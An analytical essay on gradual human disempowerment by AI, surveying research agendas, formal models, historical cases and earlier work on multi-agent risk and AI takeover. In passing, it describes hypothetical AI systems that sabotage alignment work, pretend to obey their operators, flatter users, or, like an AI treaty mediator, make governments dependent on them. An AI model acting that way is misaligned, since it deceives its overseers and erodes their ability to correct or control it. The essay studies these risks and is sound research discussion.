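A school that teaches children to value fair trials and a ministry that uses AI companions to make them fond of the ruling party both shape what children want. Election results can't show which kind of influence was at work, because both produce voters who sincerely support the system. A theory of system-wide alignment therefore needs another way to tell them apart.

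### Full-stack alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose distinguishing changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might realise that both are ways of respecting the listener, which helps explain when each should come first. Someone who has come to crave an app has no comparable reason for the change.

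Their wider goal is to align both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments, and information about values gets lost on the way up. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The system, the company and the investors may all meet their targets without the user finding that connection.

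Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way institutions represent values. A ranking of preferences leaves out people's reasons, so an addiction can look the same as a commitment. Written principles are often too vague. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Edelman and colleagues propose instead "thick models of value", which record values in a structured form, with their justifications and relations to one another.

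The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. In one test, a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked them to look past slogans and consider what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who first preferred "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to focus on whether she could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and software combined these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

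This is impressive for such a divisive question, but the experiment produced guidance for a chatbot and did not change how an institution behaves. The method also assumes a particular view of values. A participant who values obedience to scripture in its own right might object that the interview had replaced it with something more secular.

Edelman and colleagues also propose market intermediaries, which would negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much their products improved those consumers' lives. This could give an AI company a reason to care whether its users flourish, but only while the users have money to spend. The whole programme has the same problem, because better records of what people want don't give an institution a reason to act on them once it no longer needs those people. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

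### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. We can often predict what a company will do from its goals, just as we can with its employees. Kulveit wants to describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object, while allowing them to have different beliefs and goals about each other. For example, a company might benefit from more loyal employees. Ideally, the theory could also express what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts. Kulveit compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a lot about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

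Douglas wants such a theory to explain why power does not become centralised under the United States Constitution. The traditional answer is that Congress, the president and the courts each have reasons to defend their own powers. A formal theory would specify when this works, and whether it would still work if AI systems from one company staffed all three branches. It should also explain partial failures, since the presidency has gained much power since 1789. Gafni's model of groups that vote on their own voting rules captures part of this, but its members' aims never change, so it leaves out how institutions influence people.

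The mathematics has begun with something smaller than a society. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent *i* as a probability distribution *P*ᵢ, which gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the agent favours. A group combines its members by multiplying their probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ *P*ᵢ(*o*)^βᵢ

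Here *o* is an outcome, βᵢ is the weight of member *i*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member gains from joining if the average of log *P*ᵢ(*o*) is higher under the group's distribution than under the member's own.

Suppose Ana and Ben have an equal say in what happens to an empty building. Both favour a library, but they disagree about the alternatives.

| | Library | Clinic | Sports hall | Ana's score |
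|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Ben alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −1.07 |
| Average of the two | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Multiplied by the formula | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |

Multiplying raises Ana's score from −0.54 to −0.51 and, by symmetry, Ben's too. It strengthens the option they share and weakens the ones either strongly dislikes. Simple averaging leaves both worse off than alone. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without hurting another. They also prove that with only two possible outcomes, two agents who differ can't both benefit even from multiplying, because the result lies between their positions. With three or more outcomes, everyone can sometimes gain, although some sets of agents are incompatible whatever their weights.

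Lee and colleagues developed this theory for neural networks, whose training rewards the logarithm of probability. People don't necessarily value outcomes that way. More importantly for gradual disempowerment, the theory doesn't model dependence. It can show whether Ana gains from joining Ben, but not what happens to her when Ben no longer needs her help to build the library.

Treating every large system as an agent may also be a mistake. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), complex collective behaviour isn't enough to show that a collective is an agent. There should also be evidence that it maintains itself, that things can go well or badly for it as a whole, and that the agency of its parts doesn't fully explain its behaviour. A company might meet these criteria more easily than a culture.

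### Simulated societies

Douglas hopes that simulations of hundreds of AI agents will show which ideas spread among them, and how well they get out of a bad situation that none can escape on its own. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that a society needs both a large population and sustained interaction. Two or three agents haggling over prices are too few to form communities. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people but form no lasting relationships and don't influence one another over time.

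Even small simulations can be informative. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues found that bystanders in their grid worlds lost empowerment far more often when the assistant inferred its user's goal than when it maximised the user's empowerment.

A larger simulation could test implicit alignment. Researchers could simulate a town council that depends on residents' work for its revenue, replace the workers with machines a tenth at a time, and record how closely the council's spending matches what residents ask for. A sudden drop in how closely they match would suggest a threshold. But language models are trained on text about oil states and robot takeovers, so the simulated council might neglect its residents because that is how such stories usually go. Repeating the experiment with differently trained models and a disguised setting would reduce this problem.

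### A model of declining human capacity

Equations are cheaper to run than simulated towns. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that neglect slow, invisible problems because AI systems direct attention to dramatic ones. The main variable, *C*, is people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. *D* is the share of decisions they delegate to AI. If their skills go unused, capacity after each year becomes

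*C* × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where δ (delta) is the loss from delegation and α (alpha) the loss from lack of practice. Sahoo sets δ to 0.08 and α to 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions and doesn't practise therefore loses 13% of its capacity a year, and about half in five years. Delegation rises as capacity falls, and also as AI amplifies dramatic events.

With these values, capacity falls below the point of practical recovery in 15 to 20 years. With other values, this takes 8 to 50 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions delay the fall to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term prevention delay it to about 38. Capacity recovers only when protected budgets are combined with decisions reserved for human deliberation, separate public forums, and barriers between the economy, politics and culture.

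These results are much less informative than they look. The formula has no term that can increase capacity, so Sahoo has assumed the decline that the model is supposed to explain. If training restored 13% of capacity a year, the institution in the example would lose nothing, and the question would be whether anyone would pay for the training. The equations also have no separate variables for the economy, politics and culture. Sahoo describes the feedback among these three only in words, and treats the amplification of dramatic events as an outside input.

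The evidence for the numbers is weak too. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one source for the rate at which unused skills fade, is about short-term memory and argues that it doesn't fade with time. As a historical test, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure, such as how often officials challenge AI recommendations, than as a forecast.

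### Evidence from history

Historical cases contain the feedback that these equations leave out. For each case on his list, Douglas wants to know how and why power moved across several societal systems. The samurai, Japan's hereditary military class, are a good example. In 1873, five years after the Meiji Restoration, the new government introduced conscription. In 1876 it replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds that gave most of them a smaller income. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled the next year, an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them.

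The samurai had come to depend on payments from a state that no longer needed them to fight. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar for everyone. But former samurai led the new government, and many others became officials, teachers or police officers, so losing the old role did not always mean losing influence. The government also replaced the samurai with other people, who could still refuse orders.

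Douglas also suggests studying how the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms changed the balance of power. At the July 2025 workshop, the legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana proposed using corporations to study alignment, since the law has long tried to make them serve the public. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an audience member suggested examining how companies drift from their shareholders' interests and what has prevented this drift.

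Historians know how past events turned out, which makes it easy to find causes afterwards. Duvenaud and Radford are training language models only on old text, which could help reduce this hindsight bias. A model trained on nothing written after 1870 can forecast the fate of the samurai without hindsight, as long as its training data contains no later prefaces or catalogue notes. But history offers few transfers of power on this scale, and in all of them the winners still needed human workers and soldiers. A forecasting method that works well on the past could fail when the winners no longer need them.

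### AI that works with people

Companies could also slow the loss of influence by building AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Douglas proposes better interfaces, as well as benchmarks for human-AI teams, which would give developers a score to improve. He cites Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and would like similar tools for other fields. Such systems are difficult to train because it is easier to teach a model to make users think it did what they wanted than to teach it to ask good questions, and because tests with real people are expensive.

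A benchmark for complementarity should reward how much better a person and an AI system perform together than the system does alone. Suppose a person working alone solves 60 problems out of 100, an AI system solves 80, and the two together solve 88. The person adds 8. If a new model solves 95 with or without the person's help, the team's score has risen, but the person no longer contributes anything. The benchmark would need some protection against developers who widen the gap by making the system worse on its own. Testers should also ask whether the results reflect what the person wanted, because *Who's in Charge?* warns that teams could succeed while their work drifts from human values.

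A commenter on Douglas's post objected that full automation would probably follow quickly, so complementary AI would at best delay it a little. Making AI more useful to people would also attract more investment in AI generally, which could speed up the development of systems that replace them. Another commenter argued that automating 90% of a job captures little of the value if a firm still has to employ someone for the rest.

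Douglas agreed that full automation is the likely default, but thought the period when people with AI outperform AI alone is especially valuable for solving other problems. He also suspected that many developers build fully autonomous agents because they are an obvious target, and would build something else if they knew what to aim for. The objection seems right about the long term, but a few more years in which employers and governments need people would help if countries used that time to build strong democratic institutions, as Norway did before it found oil.

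### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at nearly everything, but that human values might remain competitive. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard. The parent's values direct the guard's work. AI systems could similarly earn money and provide protection for people who no longer work.

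Carlsmith then distinguishes two reasons why good values might lose even if everyone's AI were perfectly aligned. The first is an arms race. Both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both could gain from an agreement, which AI delegates might help them reach. The second is competition from "locusts", Carlsmith's term for agents that value only growth and the consumption of resources. No such agreement is possible with them because they have no interest in slowing down. Suppose one group spends part of its income on art and leisure and grows by 2% a year, while a group of locusts reinvests everything and grows by 3%. Even if the locusts start with a tenth of the first group's wealth, they will catch up in about 236 years.

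This helps explain why Douglas expects frictionless bargaining to solve many problems but not all. The remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful, which may require strict control over what people and AI systems can do. Carlsmith finds such control frightening, because it could lead to totalitarianism or stagnation, but thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of it. He is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be, since they would need intelligence to build spaceships and might be conscious. Still, he thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is too high to let competition run freely.

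Others at the July 2025 workshop pictured different futures. Richard Ngo expects future beings to differ greatly in power and wants relations between them to resemble those between a parent and a child. Such a world could be kind, but children usually become independent, whereas people might remain dependent on AI forever. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope presented two nearer-term scenarios. In one, countries coordinate to limit autonomous AGI and rely on AI tools. In the other, technology develops in a decentralised way, so no single group controls it. The first needs an authority strong enough to enforce the limits, while the second leaves more room for the competition that worries Carlsmith.

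### What would count as progress?

A picture of the distant future is hard to test, so Douglas also asks what the world should look like in two or three years for people to feel that things were going well. Researchers could set similarly near-term goals. For example, suppose two benefits agencies plan to replace most of their staff with AI. Researchers could use a theory of nested agents to predict which agency will respond better to complaints afterward, publish the prediction, and check it a year later. A simulation would be more convincing if its main result held when researchers used a different language model.

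To work on the problem of parts and wholes, researchers could describe 50 ways of influencing what people want, from civics lessons to flattering AI companions, and apply a proposed test of legitimate influence to each. If people with opposing politics accepted most of the verdicts, including some that went against their own side, the test would give governments a more definite goal than a "friendly Leviathan".

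## Are these agendas new, or existing work under another name?

A sceptic could argue that almost every proposal described so far is existing work in AI governance, labour economics, deliberative democracy or cooperative AI, with a more frightening motive. Labour economists have tracked automation and wages for decades. Well before 2025, governments were drafting rules for human oversight of AI, political scientists were running citizens' assemblies, and computer scientists were building software agents that negotiate.

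Proponents accept that the agendas are partly existing work. Douglas wants a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other, and he wouldn't be surprised if most of the pieces already existed. He compares it to information theory and game theory, which both turned out to be very natural ideas.

To distinguish a new contribution from a new motive, it helps to ask whether a proposal addresses a different problem, uses a different mechanism, or judges success differently. For example, a law might require a person to review a bank's AI loan decisions. Such laws are usually meant to catch mistakes, and that reason weakens if the AI system becomes more accurate than any reviewer. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would still want the law, because it makes the bank employ people who can refuse to go along with its decisions. The mechanism is the same in both cases,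 but the problem is different, and so is the evidence that would show the law had failed.

### Earlier warnings of a slow loss of control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described much of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half of the post, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and optimising for fewer reports does not favour prevention. Investors still own shares in highly profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. Countries that slow down fall behind. There may be no moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, and eventually people lose "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

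This is close to the definition of gradual disempowerment, and Christiano wrote even then that none of the concerns were novel. But he was describing what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if researchers succeed. For example, an investor with a perfectly honest AI adviser could still live in a country whose companies no longer need workers and whose government no longer needs taxpayers. So the 2025 paper passes the first test, provided that people can lose influence this way when AI is well aligned.

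*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, describes gradual disempowerment as a "useful lens" on misalignment and concentrated power, not as an important risk of its own. Its author had not come across a scenario that doesn't involve misalignment, disempowers everyone rather than leaving a few people in control, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup.

A danger can be new even if it is unlikely. But the condition that everyone loses influence is hard to meet. If AI replaces everyone's work and a few thousand people still own the AI companies, those people keep their influence, and "concentration of power" already describes the result. The author still accepts that the route would be distinctive, because economic, political and cultural losses could reinforce one another without any elite trying to seize power.

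Readers who thought the paper was mainly about competition connected it with the second half of Christiano's post, which concerns "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats or companies obsessed with growth. In reply, Douglas points out that influence-seeking patterns already exist in society without machine learning, and that they can be greedy without competitive pressure. A world government might end competition between states and firms, but its officials could still flatter their superiors, build factions and buy votes.

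Douglas is right that a truce between competitors wouldn't solve everything. But this doesn't distinguish the paper from Christiano's post, because greedy patterns don't depend on competition there either. The post even lists competition among the things that might stop such a pattern from dominating a system.

In January 2024, a year before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* proposed another gradual route to catastrophe. It contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues that the present-day harms of AI could lead to existential catastrophe, though many people treat the two as separate subjects.

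*Why do we need social singularity?* puts the two gradual accounts in one class, but they call for different measurements, one of a society's resilience and the other of its people's influence. Suppose AI runs a country's banks, power grid and ministries so well that the country recovers from any shock within days, but its citizens have no say in any of it. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives little cause for alarm here because the country is resilient, yet its people have lost their influence. If citizens instead firmly control a power grid that fails in every storm, they have kept their influence but the country is not resilient.

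### Many people delegating to many AI systems

The closest predecessor is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Krueger later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit. *ARCHES* sorts the relations between people and AI by the number on each side. Single-principal alignment covers the case where one person or organisation delegates to one AI system. One can also delegate to many, or many to one. In multi-party delegation, many people or organisations delegate to many AI systems that affect one another.

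Critch and Krueger argue that the case of one AI system serving one principal is unlikely to last. Once a powerful AI system exists, outsiders want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, its owner can profit by selling copies, and rivals have reason to build their own. Progress on single-principal alignment can therefore do harm by making AI systems good enough to release in large numbers, possibly before anyone understands how they will interact.

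This agenda already contains some of the 2025 argument. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they can sustain an economy without people. Humanity would then lose its "trade leverage" over them. This is the loss of implicit alignment in the economy, a term introduced five years later. They also want society to monitor people's attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory, so that it would notice if AI were making people weaker.

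The agenda includes searching for *human-compatible equilibria*, which are roles where nobody gains much by replacing a person with AI. In one example of a role that is not in equilibrium, Alice writes a blog for her small business. After learning that other business owners outsource their blogs, she lets a search-optimisation firm choose the layout. When she still falls behind her competitors in Google's rankings, she hands over the headlines too, and eventually the firm writes whole posts in her name.

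The formal version builds on *program equilibrium*, in which two players each submit a program and neither wants to replace their own after seeing the other's. A person *H* and an AI system *Q* are in a human-compatible equilibrium if some program *P* is in program equilibrium with *Q* and predicts very well how *H* would behave towards *Q*. Critch and Krueger give a trivial example, a game that rewards only players who can show that they are human, and ask whether people would be irreplaceable in any other kind of game. A law that reserves a job for a human is a real-world version of the trivial game, because it creates a role that AI can't take over just by being better at it.

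Critch later developed the displacement scenario with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their paper *TASRA* (2023) describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt AI management assistants, managers automate their own jobs, and firms that insist on human workers fall behind. Eventually a group of materials, construction, freight and manufacturing companies can supply one another with no outside input.

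Life gets better for years, but then the companies begin to exhaust farmland and drinking water, and people depend on them too much to stop them. These companies have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", a phrase that clearly states the economic part of implicit alignment. Critch and Russell compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

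They also call for institutions that would oversee algorithms worldwide and assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. A new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory would support this work. System-wide alignment would draw on similar fields, plus ecology and complexity science.

### Cooperative AI

The tools for bargaining have an even longer history. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers used computers to simulate populations of interacting agents. From the 1990s they also designed agents for auctions, trading, negotiation and disaster response. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued for more research on situations where the agents' interests partly conflict, as they do in most bargaining.

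*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave this work a common name and the purpose of helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. The research covers four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that people can use these abilities to exclude or coerce others, since a group that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too.

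Dafoe and colleagues faced the charge of renaming existing work before Kulveit and colleagues did. They answered that cooperative AI was a "bet" that certain conversations between several existing fields would be productive, rather than the sum of those fields. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment agendas could make the same defence. Dafoe and colleagues also wanted a precise scope, so that their term would not become "an amorphous cloud of meaning".

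Cooperative AI is judged by joint welfare, which can rise while human influence falls. Suppose AI delegates arrange trade so well that everyone's income doubles, while AI-run firms gradually take over the decisions about what to build and where. Cooperative AI has succeeded because joint welfare has risen, but these people may be in relative disempowerment by the standard of Kulveit and colleagues.

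The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) in February 2025, a month after the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. The report's 44 authors include Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and Krier. Hammond, Chan and colleagues agree that aligning each AI system with its operator isn't enough, because the operators may have conflicting interests. They describe three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude.

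Gradual disempowerment doesn't require miscoordination, conflict or collusion. A manufacturer's AI agents could work flawlessly with its supplier's agents while both companies dismiss their staff, and someone who tested the agents only for those three failures would find nothing wrong. The report does also study selection pressures and feedback loops, which could contribute to the loss of human influence.

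Older work also contains warnings that matter for the newer proposals. In another story by Critch and Russell, governments negotiate treaties with the help of an AI mediator that learns to increase its own use. It settles small disputes in ways that satisfy the staff involved, but the agreements become so complicated that the governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. Developers of AI delegates should test for this kind of dependence, which user satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal.

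### Eight proposals and their predecessors

The table compares eight proposals from the 2025 paper and Douglas's list with the nearest earlier work.

| Proposal | Nearest predecessor | What the newer agenda adds |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI's share of GDP | Labour economics and national accounts | A separate category for AI, and a reading of lower labour income as lost influence |
| Detect feedback between societal systems early | Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms | Influence as the quantity to follow, instead of resilience |
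| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Safety regulation and administrative law | A reason to involve people even where AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Tax AI revenue | Earlier proposals to tax robots | The question of whether the state would still need its citizens |
| Give people AI delegates | Automated negotiation; Dafoe and colleagues | Little in method; the aim of keeping up with institutions that use AI |
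| Simulate hundreds of AI agents | Agent simulations since the 1970s; Hammond and colleagues | More attention to how ideas spread among AI systems |
| Develop a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other | Social theory; Critch and Krueger on multi-party delegation | A common mathematical description of the whole and its parts |
| Build AI that complements people | Critch and Krueger's human-compatible equilibria | Benchmarks that developers can try to improve on |

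None of the eight agendas depends on a mechanism that was unknown before 2025, so the sceptic is right about most of the methods. The newer agendas mostly add a purpose and a way to tell whether a proposal has worked, so they do much better on the tests of problem and success than on the test of mechanism. Someone who wants to build an AI delegate should start with the negotiation literature and would lose little by never reading about gradual disempowerment. Someone designing an AI tax would lose more by skipping it, because economists usually ask how much revenue a tax raises and how it affects investment, not whether it makes the government less dependent on its people.

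### What the older frameworks leave out

Three ideas in the 2025 paper have the best claim to be new: that people stand to lose implicit alignment, that researchers should measure human influence, and that a remedy in one societal system shouldn't weaken another.

Earlier work clearly anticipates implicit alignment in two of the three systems. The passages on trade leverage and the production web do so for the economy, and political science research on oil-rich governments, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, does so for the state. The argument about culture is the most likely to be new. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls it "a great point" that harmful ideas would no longer be held back by their need for human followers, though it treats the result as less worrying, since people who still own most of the wealth could refuse to pay for a culture that harms them.

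Measuring human influence isn't new. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government then did. They concluded that average citizens had little independent influence once the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups were taken into account. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. The dispute matters to anyone building an index of human influence because it shows that influence is hard to tell from coincidence, even with good data on a single country.

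Critch and Russell's test of whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated economy also measures influence, but only the influence humanity has as a last resort. Suppose a government can switch off the AI system that runs its food supply, but doing so would cause a month of hunger. The government technically keeps control but will almost never use it, and nobody asks the public which farms should close. Kulveit and colleagues are also interested in everyday influence over decisions like that one, and in how it varies between the economy, the state and culture.

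The third idea, avoiding a shifted burden, resembles Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 result in economics that removing one of several distortions in an economy can make matters worse. Critch and Krueger likewise discuss the side effects of their research directions one at a time. For example, AI that finds plans acceptable to people with different beliefs could leave those people with less reason to find out who is right.

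The newer idea is that the risk will move to whatever people come to depend on next, such as the state when public payments replace wages. This prediction could be wrong in particular cases, but it is more specific than a general warning about side effects, so an auditor can use it to decide where to look first. Of the three ideas, this one adds the most to the earlier AI literature.

Multi-party delegation implied only part of this. It covers the loss of economic leverage, since that happens when many organisations delegate to many AI systems. However, Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if its members are well enough organised. A ministry that delegates to ten AI systems and dismisses 4,900 of its 5,000 staff is therefore still one stakeholder with ten systems, although it now needs far fewer people who could object to its decisions. Critch and Krueger leave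 open when an institution should count as one stakeholder. Implicit alignment suggests that answering this partly requires looking at whom the institution depends on.

The two agendas also define failure differently. Critch and Krueger focus on human extinction, partly because people can agree more easily on what it is, and deliberately leave out futures where people survive without flourishing. A comfortable population with no say in anything would fall outside their scope unless its position later threatened its survival. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of influence itself as part of the catastrophe.

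### Funding, credit and existing results

Funders often look for neglected problems, and how neglected this one seems depends on which work is counted under its name. The Shallow Review estimate of five to ten full-time researchers covers a narrowly defined field. Including everyone who works on cooperative AI, deliberation and the economics of automation would give a far larger number. Neither figure is much use for the field as a whole, so it makes more sense to ask how neglected each proposal is.

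A project on AI negotiators can already apply to computer science programmes for funding, and companies such as Walmart will pay for the results. It is less obvious who would fund a project on whether an AI tax makes a government less responsive. Economists would study the tax and political scientists the government, but the interesting question is how the two are connected. A funder who cares about gradual disempowerment would probably add more by funding the tax project.

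Credit for these ideas is hard to assign because the same people wrote some of the older and newer work. Krueger helped develop the delegation framework, and Kulveit contributed to the report on multi-agent risks, so any renaming of those ideas would partly be a renaming of their own work.

The idea of gradual disempowerment also draws on work well outside AI research. In *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, one of the 2025 paper's co-authors compares its main argument to left-wing critiques of capitalism, but adds that governments, including communist ones, can also turn on people they don't need. The post also mentions evolutionary arguments that AI will outcompete people, and *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay about coordination failures. The co-author says the paper "coined the term" and is pleased that the term has caught on, especially among people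 who find stories of rogue AI less convincing.

That success brings the danger that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to avoid. The co-author admits that the concept has become mixed up with the argument that it could be catastrophic. Many people now use the term mainly for the loss of skills, a concern that the co-author doesn't fully understand or accept. If "gradual disempowerment" comes to cover falling wages, lazy thinking and lobbying, two researchers could both claim to have reduced it by working on different problems.

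A name also affects which remedies people consider. The post compares AI to a button that pays $1 million and slightly warms the planet each time someone presses it. A commenter replies that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, we would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. The commenter therefore prefers the term "human safety problems", which suggests making people wiser before worrying about how to keep them in charge.

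The most practical reason to acknowledge earlier work is that its results could improve the forecasts. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, feedback only makes things worse in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, whereas real societies also push back. People organise and resist technologies that threaten their freedom, and countries take different paths.

The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do propose ways for people to respond. But it is right that forecasts of disempowerment need to include people's responses. Sahoo's equations leave them out, since human capacity can only fall in them. Research on strikes and protest movements could give modellers evidence on how quickly workers organise when they expect to lose their jobs and how often they win.

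## Should alignment researchers change what they work on?

Most alignment researchers work on single-principal alignment, which includes catching AI systems that only pretend to obey their operators. If people could lose influence even after this work succeeded, some of these researchers might do more good elsewhere. There are roughly four views on this:

- *No change.* Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks aligned AI would help people solve the problem and that most of the work can wait.
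- *A change at the margin.* In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that research on AI escaping human control still gets far too little investment, and that research on gradual disempowerment gets even less relative to what it needs.
- *A major shift.* Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its operator is not sufficient, so researchers also have to study whole societies.
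- *Rejection of the premise.* Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, who wrote *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to come true because they leave out how societies react.

### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

Davidson makes the case for waiting by comparing gradual disempowerment with faster dangers. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would take years and happen in plain view. People would understand it better as it unfolded, and they would have much more capable AI to help them respond. They would also have a strong reason to act if they all stood to lose everything.

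Davidson adds that human officials can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand their decisions to an aligned AI that does the job better could be a serious mistake.

AI systems could also improve alignment themselves. Companies could set millions of them to work on it, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems are aligned enough to make real progress, their successors will be better aligned and make further progress. If they sabotage the work, the danger is the familiar one of AI seeking power. Davidson therefore doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for the years that gradual disempowerment would take. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the question, so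 the figure deserves little weight.

The main weakness of waiting is that people may become less able to respond while they learn more about the problem. For example, police officers can refuse a government's orders, but they lose that power if the government stops employing them.

Duvenaud also doubts that good advice is enough. He agrees that aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but points out that people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. His example of failed coordination is the AI industry, whose leaders largely agreed that AI was dangerous and responded by founding rival companies. He expects powerful people to get the best systems first and use them mostly for themselves, though he would expect a very good outcome if everyone received a highly capable AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity.

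Davidson also tried to write the most convincing scenario for the opposing view. In it, developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer AI that flatters them and the truth makes the developers look bad. The few people who still use truthful AI warn everyone else, who take the warnings as insults. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, though still unlikely. This version should interest alignment researchers most, because people end up worse off even though the technical problem is solved.

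### Can human owners keep pace?

A more precise form of the optimistic view relies on the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from an argument in game theory. In a game such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy themselves.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. People with aligned AI and similar resources can copy whatever an AI system with its own goals does to gain influence, and decide later how to use that influence. For example, if the system buys computing power and reinvests the profits, they can do the same. Douglas compares this to keeping up with the economy by holding an index fund.

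Davidson uses this reasoning to argue that people would keep their economic power without wages. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to human owners, whose AI can invest it as well as anyone's. If AI systems could earn wages, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

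People who copy an AI's investment strategy can still fall behind it, because they have to spend some of their money on living expenses. Suppose Ada's savings earn 10% a year, the same as an AI-run fund. The fund reinvests everything, while Ada spends 3% of her savings each year, so they grow by 7%. After 50 years she has about 29 times as much money, but her wealth relative to the fund's is a quarter of what it was.

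Ada would be rich, which supports another objection on Douglas's list, that total wealth will grow faster than the human share shrinks. But her influence depends partly on her relative wealth. If she and the fund bid for the same land, a 29-fold increase in her savings won't help her against a fund that has grown 117-fold.

Davidson accepts that people who own nothing have nothing to invest, and he expects wealth to become concentrated among a few human owners. As one remedy, he suggests that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then depend less on what each new government decided to pay them.

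People who live on investments would still need a state that protected their property. A commenter replying to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf points out that someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if they lose them. The commenter adds that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with excellent advice. Davidson answers that such barriers would concentrate wealth among the people with access, not transfer it to AI. He seems right, but that doesn't help the people without access.

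Some kinds of influence can't be copied. A minority with truthful AI can invest as well as the majority, but Davidson acknowledges that it will still lose a vote. And people who care about anything besides growth can't fully copy "locusts", which care only about growth.

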